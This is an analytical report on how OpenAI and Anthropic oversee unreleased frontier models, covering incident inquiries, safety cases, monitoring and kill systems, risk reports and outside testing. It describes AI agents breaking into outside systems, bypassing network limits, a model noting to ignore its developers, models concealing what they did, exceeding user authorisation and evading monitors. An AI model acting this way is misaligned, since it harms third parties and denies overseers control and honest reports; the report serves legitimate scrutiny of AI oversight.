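OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it had marked. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating cuts. METR stands by its findings, and I see no sign in its unflattering account of motive that it softened them much.

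Despite these limits, the public now knows more about that week than about most of what happens inside AI companies. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents. According to METR's outline of them, OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This kind of inquiry can show what a model did over long stretches of unsupervised work, but it can begin only after somebody notices that something went wrong, which is too late to prevent harm to the victim.

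### Other incidents

OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. In one, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without permission and opened both public and private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, and took another 30 days to inform the Australian government.

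The first of those delays depended on detection, so better monitoring might shorten it. The second came from choice or procedure, since OpenAI already knew what its agent had done. OpenAI has since notified dozens of organisations that its agents had bypassed their security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and it expects the review to last several months.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to public websites. An unreleased model from the Astra family had written notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes.

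OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days to publish straightforward cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. The Hugging Face and Australian incidents would probably both fall into this group, so the public may wait longest to hear about the cases that harm outsiders. The deadlines are voluntary. According to a commentator quoted by Transformer, even the Hugging Face break-in seemingly did not qualify for mandatory reporting under state AI laws.

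### The September pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were to pause the activity.

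The new arrangements soon partly failed. On 20 September, an agent in training that was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post got around the network restrictions and sent a public chatbot 18 requests for help, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. The monitoring caught this about 15 minutes after the agent made contact, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it by hand.

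Detection within minutes was a large improvement on July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice an attack on another company. The human decision was now the slow part. OpenAI also found earlier cases of the same kind, and its monitoring had rated some of them too low in severity.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

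### Safety cases and the lawsuit

The September run had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI assumed in it that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second held only partly. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

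In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every research job that uses agents must now have an approved safety case, and the system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This would not have solved the main problem in September, because the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job.

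OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups these measures into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without a live internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI acknowledges this raises the risk. At that stage, the company relies more on the model's training, system-level protections and live monitoring. A model can therefore gain much of its freedom to act while the public still cannot use it.

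Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the case goes forward, the state can seek documents and sworn testimony on subjects that METR had to leave out, including what happened to the warning in late May. This process is slow, and much of the information may stay confidential.

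### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued soon after the break-in that outside testing should begin during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. In his view, a capable model with the wrong aims will do damage during training or internal tests, so outside testing that starts just before launch is too late.

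Hobbhahn's organisation does this kind of testing and stands to gain from more of it, but the dates support his argument. The agents' messages began in May, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Outside testers could have looked into this weeks before the attack. Testing models only just before launch would have missed this one, since OpenAI never planned to launch it.

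Early access for outside testers would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the warning signs in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Outside testers would have helped only if they had recognised the danger and been free to raise it with senior managers or the public. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing and tighter controls help but do not solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than the people trying to contain it.

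The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November partly follow Hobbhahn's advice. Apollo Research is examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

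Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four outside organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The objection matters because the failure in May happened partly because one team had seen a problem and another had never heard about it. Assessors could read every transcript of a model's work and still not learn this.

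## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's reports on unreleased models

Most of what OpenAI has published about the behaviour of its unreleased models came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's policy is to report regularly on the risks of some internal models, whether or not there has been an incident. The policy had its first real test in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to release to the public.

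### Forty-two days of internal use

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Such a review checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic had never held one at this stage before, but it wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. It judged the review successful, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

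Anthropic published its account of the model on 7 April, 42 days later. By then staff were using Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, often as an agent working alone. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, says that the model could not manage access permissions. But the model had the opportunity to do most of the things the company feared, such as undermining safety research or planting flaws in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic therefore had to argue that the model was unlikely to try these things and that the company's monitoring would probably catch an attempt.

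A one-day review can't show how a model behaves over weeks of real work. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, some only after staff had begun using the model. Early versions also took improper actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. Anthropic thought the errors posed no significant risk with a model of this ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

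Internal use therefore worked as the kind of safety test that OpenAI later recommended, except that Anthropic went straight from a one-day review to widespread use instead of starting with a few users.

The model also changed during those weeks. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger April version that went to partners. Most of the evaluations in the system card cover the final version, so they are better evidence about the model partners received than about the versions Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

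### A system card without a general release

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can be used to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic therefore restricted the release to Project Glasswing, which had 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

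Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. The card is more than 240 pages long, and Anthropic published it to document the model while developing the next generation for the public.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations. They tested it for hacking ability, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took their results into account in its own risk assessment. The card has separate sections for outside tests of the model's autonomy, hacking and alignment, including one on work by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

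Two other outside assessments concerned the model's welfare. One was by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have morally important interests, and the other was by a clinical psychiatrist. Anthropic concluded from these and its own work that Mythos Preview seemed the most psychologically settled model it had trained, though some concerns remained. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It could do so because Eleos had written its own report, which is a good reason for outside testers to publish separately.

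The card covers much more than most of the testing described so far, but readers still had to take its most important judgements on trust. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. This would have been a serious warning sign if AI had caused the acceleration by speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic concluded that other factors were responsible, but it was less confident in its overall view of this risk than it had been for any earlier model. The evidence about what had sped up Anthropic's research was inside the company.

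The *Alignment Risk Update* has gaps of its own. Anthropic removed some passages to prevent misuse or protect commercial information, and promised to show them to some outside reviewers. It also acknowledged that it had not measured how well it screened out training tasks that might reward bad behaviour, and that some problematic tasks had got through. Partners could not fill these gaps, because they would learn little from security work about how the model behaved as a researcher inside Anthropic.

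### When Anthropic must report on an internal model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3 introduced risk reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its relevant models together, along with its security and other safeguards. The first was February's *Risk Report* (2026), which is meant to assess the company's activities as a whole, including models that run only in-house.

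Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day staff got Mythos Preview. The company revised it four times in the next five months, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Both versions require a risk report every three to six months, but they differ on several points that affect internal models:

| | Version 3.0, 24 February | Version 3.4, 8 July |
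|---|---|---|
| Internal models a report must cover | Those that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models | Those that Anthropic determines could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those of models in an earlier risk report |
| Date the report describes | Date of publication | Up to 30 days before publication |
| Analysis between reports | Within 30 days of determining that an internal model meets the test above | Within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks of these two kinds significantly exceed those of all models already analysed in public |
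| Redactions | Permitted for reasons that include law, trade secrets, public safety and privacy | Same reasons, but Anthropic must disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly |
| Staff who receive the full text | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
| Outside review | Required if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted | Same rule, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review |

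Both versions require reports to cover internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In deciding which other internal models to cover, Anthropic also had to consider, under version 3.0, the risk that a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.4 drops this criterion, perhaps because few people can use an internal model and the company knows who they are. But METR's warnings about theft and misuse by employees still apply.

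Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared an internal model with publicly available ones. Under version 3.4, it compares the model with those in earlier reports, which may themselves be internal. This avoids repeating the same analysis, but several small increases in risk could add up before Anthropic had to report on any of them.

The requirement for outside review depends on two judgements. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.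 Anthropic would not count a large speedup from AI tools as crossing the threshold if other sources of progress slowed and the overall pace stayed the same.

A review also depends on the report omitting so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, its Responsible Scaling Officer or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can decide that it does. The trust gained the power to request a review in April 2026 and must also approve the reviewers. It can therefore start a review without management, but it has to choose to do so.

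Reviewers receive nearly the whole text, have 30 days to comment, and may criticise Anthropic publicly as long as they keep its confidential information secret. These terms are better than many outside evaluators get. But the policy did not require an outside review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model, because Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

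Under the policy, Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work once its models approach fully automated research, and to use AI to search those logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic ties its plans at this threshold to a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

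### The dispute over the missing discussion

Soon after the April announcement, the online forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that the company had probably broken its own policy. The post relied on two rules in version 3.0 of the policy, which applied for most of the 42 days.

When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. It published the discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April, but said in its announcement of Project Glasswing that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving the model to partners counted as public deployment, the discussion was weeks late.

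A commenter objected that "public" most naturally means available to the general public, which Mythos Preview never was. The post's author had a good reply in Anthropic's system card, which cites this rule to explain why the company was publishing an analysis of the model. However, the card uses the word "releases" where the policy uses "publicly deploys". The commenter thought someone might have written the passage when Anthropic still planned a general release, or copied it from an earlier card.

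Anthropic's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "public", although the card supports the critics. If only a general release counts as public deployment, the policy had no clear rule for a model used by some of the world's largest software companies. If any use outside Anthropic counts, the company did not meet its own requirement. Version 3.4 of the policy still does not define public deployment in its rules on when to report.

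The other rule concerns internal use. Version 3.0 gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion after determining that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic missed this deadline by about two weeks if it made that determination on the day staff got Mythos Preview, since the discussion was then due in late March. It did not miss the deadline if it made the determination after about 8 March, or never made it.

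The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to assess the case, and it found a strong argument that Anthropic should have reported sooner. Its analysis quoted the company as admitting that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. The author was less convinced, because Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models, and it is unclear whether an increase from one very low level to another is "significant".

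The more serious problem is that Anthropic controls when the 30 days start. The policy did not require it to decide by any particular date whether an internal model posed greater risks, so it could put off the decision and use a model for months without being late. The author wanted Anthropic to decide before internal use begins, which would be sensible, because the main danger from such a model is what it might do inside the company. Under version 3.4, the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes its determination.

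Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five days before the system card appeared, and changed the wording of the test for internal models. The author pointed out that the new wording could not excuse missing a deadline that had passed in March. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification.

The comments under the post include no reply from Anthropic. Some commenters defended the company, but others were impatient with that defence, and one complained that Anthropic tends to imply a commitment and then retreat to a narrower reading when people object. The post's author thought that the delay itself mattered little, but that a company unable to follow its own checklist might also fail at harder safety decisions made under pressure. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company has followed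 its procedures. That review could settle whether the discussion was late.

### The August report on Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The report described the company as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap allowed under a rule that version 3.4 had introduced the week before 15 July. The gap gives Anthropic time to check the report, but it also means the contents can be out of date by publication. For example, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in six days after the coverage date.

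The report gives limited accounts of two internal models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work, though the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

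Model 2's lead looks small on one measure and larger on another. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, it is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have concentrated on skills it needed in-house, as thezvi suggests. If so, general benchmarks would understate the model's ability at the work that gives the public most reason to worry about internal models.

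Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work. Staff were therefore relying on an exploratory model for ordinary work. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic kept Model 2 in-house because it was specialised, dangerous or too useful to competitors.

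In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity tests. One of these disclosures was probably Anthropic's own. According to thezvi, Anthropic had run a test in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

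The change in rating is hard to interpret because the definition of the risk also changed. In February, Anthropic included harm from honest mistakes a model made in high-stakes situations. The April update on Mythos Preview left out such mistakes, and so did the August report, according to thezvi. He objected that much of the damage at OpenAI in July was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do, not deliberate sabotage. An assessment that focuses on intentional harm could miss similar incidents.

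Anthropic's argument also depends heavily on the claim that its models cannot reliably hide dangerous behaviour. According to thezvi, the company admits that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The claim is plausible for current models, but the evidence comes mostly from tests, and a model that recognised it was being tested could behave differently.

The report did reveal mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. It described agents that had access to sensitive resources without being monitored or restricted. It also disclosed that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes another lapse, in which the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on contractors'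 chats for 11 months, until April 2026. Users of the public product could not have noticed, because the filters did run on their chats.

thezvi had doubted that risk reports would be useful, but these disclosures made him view them more favourably. He thought Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to, assuming it had not silently left out the worst. Critics outside the company can dispute a report's contents, but they need someone with access to check for omissions.

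### What outside reviewers saw

METR has been Anthropic's main outside reviewer. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to review a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work (Anthropic, 2025). In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions.

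METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the February report where Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR used material from its earlier review and received a private supplement with the questions from a staff survey, some results of internal monitoring and an internal review. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not contain enough evidence to support it.

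Opus 4.6 already did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show whether it was close to the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it near zero would both have chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

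Anthropic contacted the five employees who initially gave higher answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question again. It also worried that contacting only those who gave alarming answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that the results would be one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, which might also have influenced their answers.

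METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction could still speed up AI progress enormously. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy partly allows for this, since a doubling in the pace of progress can cross the threshold without full automation.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important scientific field. A model like Model 2 has no public users, so there would be no such evidence from public use. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have judged some of the problems severe enough to reject the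 conclusion.

The review took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview when the review began, and METR stated that its findings did not apply to that model. Even a careful, critical outside review can therefore be out of date about the company's strongest model by the time it is published.

During this trial of the process, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review altogether or to remove sensitive information from it. It did neither, and it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

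METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic had published it and another that took expected corrections into account. METR (2026) recommended reading the original version. One of the corrections was to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the survey question. Only someone with access to the company's private records could have discovered this.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have done the same for the August report. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review when he wrote, and he urged it to do so next time. The report included a review by Claude, which raised a concern about how Anthropic's training might have affected its safety evidence. A model can find real faults in a long document, but Claude is Anthropic's product and belongs to the model family the report assesses.

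## GPT-6.1 Astra and the dispute over keeping models in-house

Anthropic said little about why it kept Model 2 in-house. OpenAI was more open about why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, though it gave no measurements to support its reasons. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, where the model would handle complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the launch because the model fell short of its safety and alignment standards.

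*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes two faults first reported by The Wall Street Journal. The model tended to go beyond what its user had authorised without checking back. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

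Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas and attributed this to a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, but a model that persists has more chances to continue when it should stop. METR had seen something similar in the July break-in, when some of OpenAI's agents tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

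OpenAI probably gave up less by scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra than the news suggested. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* calls GPT-6 Astra the "underlying model", and an online essay from September, *GPT 6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, says GPT-6.1 was trained largely within a week. If both are right, the company shelved one round of further training and kept the expensive base model. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* notes that OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference that week. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

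### Internal use and missing figures

Jain said that OpenAI has an extremely high bar for safety and alignment when it ships a model to users, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. This suggests a lower bar for employees, and OpenAI does have one. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, a model must pass alignment tests before internal use, then go through a period of restricted use before staff can widely use it as a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Astra could have passed those tests and still failed the ones for release.

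Press reports of the decision do not mention whether it did, or whether staff kept using the model. OpenAI had paused tool use for its most capable models after the 20 September incident, which involved a different model. If the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, staff could not have used it as an agent until October. What happened to the model after that is unknown.

A lower bar for internal use is questionable for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI found sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. According to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 described how a model doing AI research could corrupt work that later decisions rely on, for example by giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. A researcher who believed an inaccurate account might build the next model on it, which is more serious than a ChatGPT user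 losing an afternoon. OpenAI can reply that it monitors internal sessions closely and that its staff know the model's weaknesses, which is a fair defence as long as the monitoring works.

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's report of the cancellation includes alarming results from UK AISI, but those are for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't publish figures for the two faults either, although its September system card had given GPT-6 Astra's results on tests of both staying within limits and reporting honestly. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, for example, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's result on the same tasks would have shown the public how much of that improvement it had lost.

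OpenAI doesn't seem to have supplied the number later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and skips GPT-6.1 Astra. The main safety findings that thezvi quotes from the new system card make the same comparison.

The omission matters because GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has a fault similar to one that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The problem may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have become more tolerant of it. Outsiders can't tell which without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra.

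### What outsiders learned about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the released model, received far more attention. OpenAI launched it on 3 September for a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

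In its system card, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran several tests of this, some built after training so that the model could not have learned them. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

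UK AISI tested the same trait before the launch and published its findings on 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the design. The institute gave models a security task in a simulated environment, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of the task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The institute's result ran in the opposite direction from OpenAI's:

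| Share of runs in which the model… | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted targets outside a very hard hacking task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (UK AISI, in Help Net Security) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

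An older model, GPT-5.5, completed no such attacks in a smaller set of runs. UK AISI then reworded the task to limit it explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet in a few runs. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye reports that in other runs it concluded that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

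These results do not refute OpenAI's, since the tasks were different and a model can stay within one kind of limit but break another. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings. UK AISI said the main limitation of its own test was simulation awareness, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the setting was not real. UK AISI still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's figures alone suggested that the new model would do better, and only a test designed by another organisation found a case where it did worse. Nobody published a comparable outside test of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI itself judged too weak on scope.

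After the launch, Irregular, another outside evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a 100% average success rate on the evaluator's simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against fully hardened targets. In December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

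The Zero Energy result has large caveats. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models' safeguards were off and that the network had no security team to respond. Even so, organisations that might be attacked now know roughly what these models can do and at what price, but they have neither piece of information for GPT-6.1 Astra.

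Even this public attention was on the previous version. The September essay, which disputed several of the system card's conclusions about alignment, pointed out that GPT-6.1 already existed while people were still assessing GPT-6.

### The debate inside the companies

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted such decisions to become normal, according to more than two dozen sources in Mills's Axios article of 24 November. Insiders also debated whether the companies should keep training new models, Daily Sabah reports. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training halted.

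Their main technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on its tests or get past restrictions, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning from overseers. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that sources described tests in which the systems had been difficult or, at times, impossible to control. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

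An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson, who had warned that internal models are not automatically safe, said the company might delay or withhold releases even if doing so hurt its own interests. In the reported replies, neither spokesperson denied the sources' account. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits first, and IBTimes UK notes that the report included no response from executives to that allegation.

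Anonymous testimony like this is hard to use because readers cannot tell which company's model resisted control, in what test, or how often. A source familiar with a discussion may not have seen the test itself, and people who want training stopped have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. But two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, and employees of a company that depends on secrecy may have no safer way to speak.

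OpenAI's own documents give the account some support. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. The insiders seem to have been describing models that misled their monitors without being told to. That is a more serious claim, and only the companies' records could show whether it is true.

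Members of Congress responded by asking to hear from the employees raising the alarm, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from them directly. Public testimony would let others question the employees, but few are likely to volunteer without legal protection, which some state laws now offer.

Six days after the Axios article, Anthropic did part of what the insiders had been debating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

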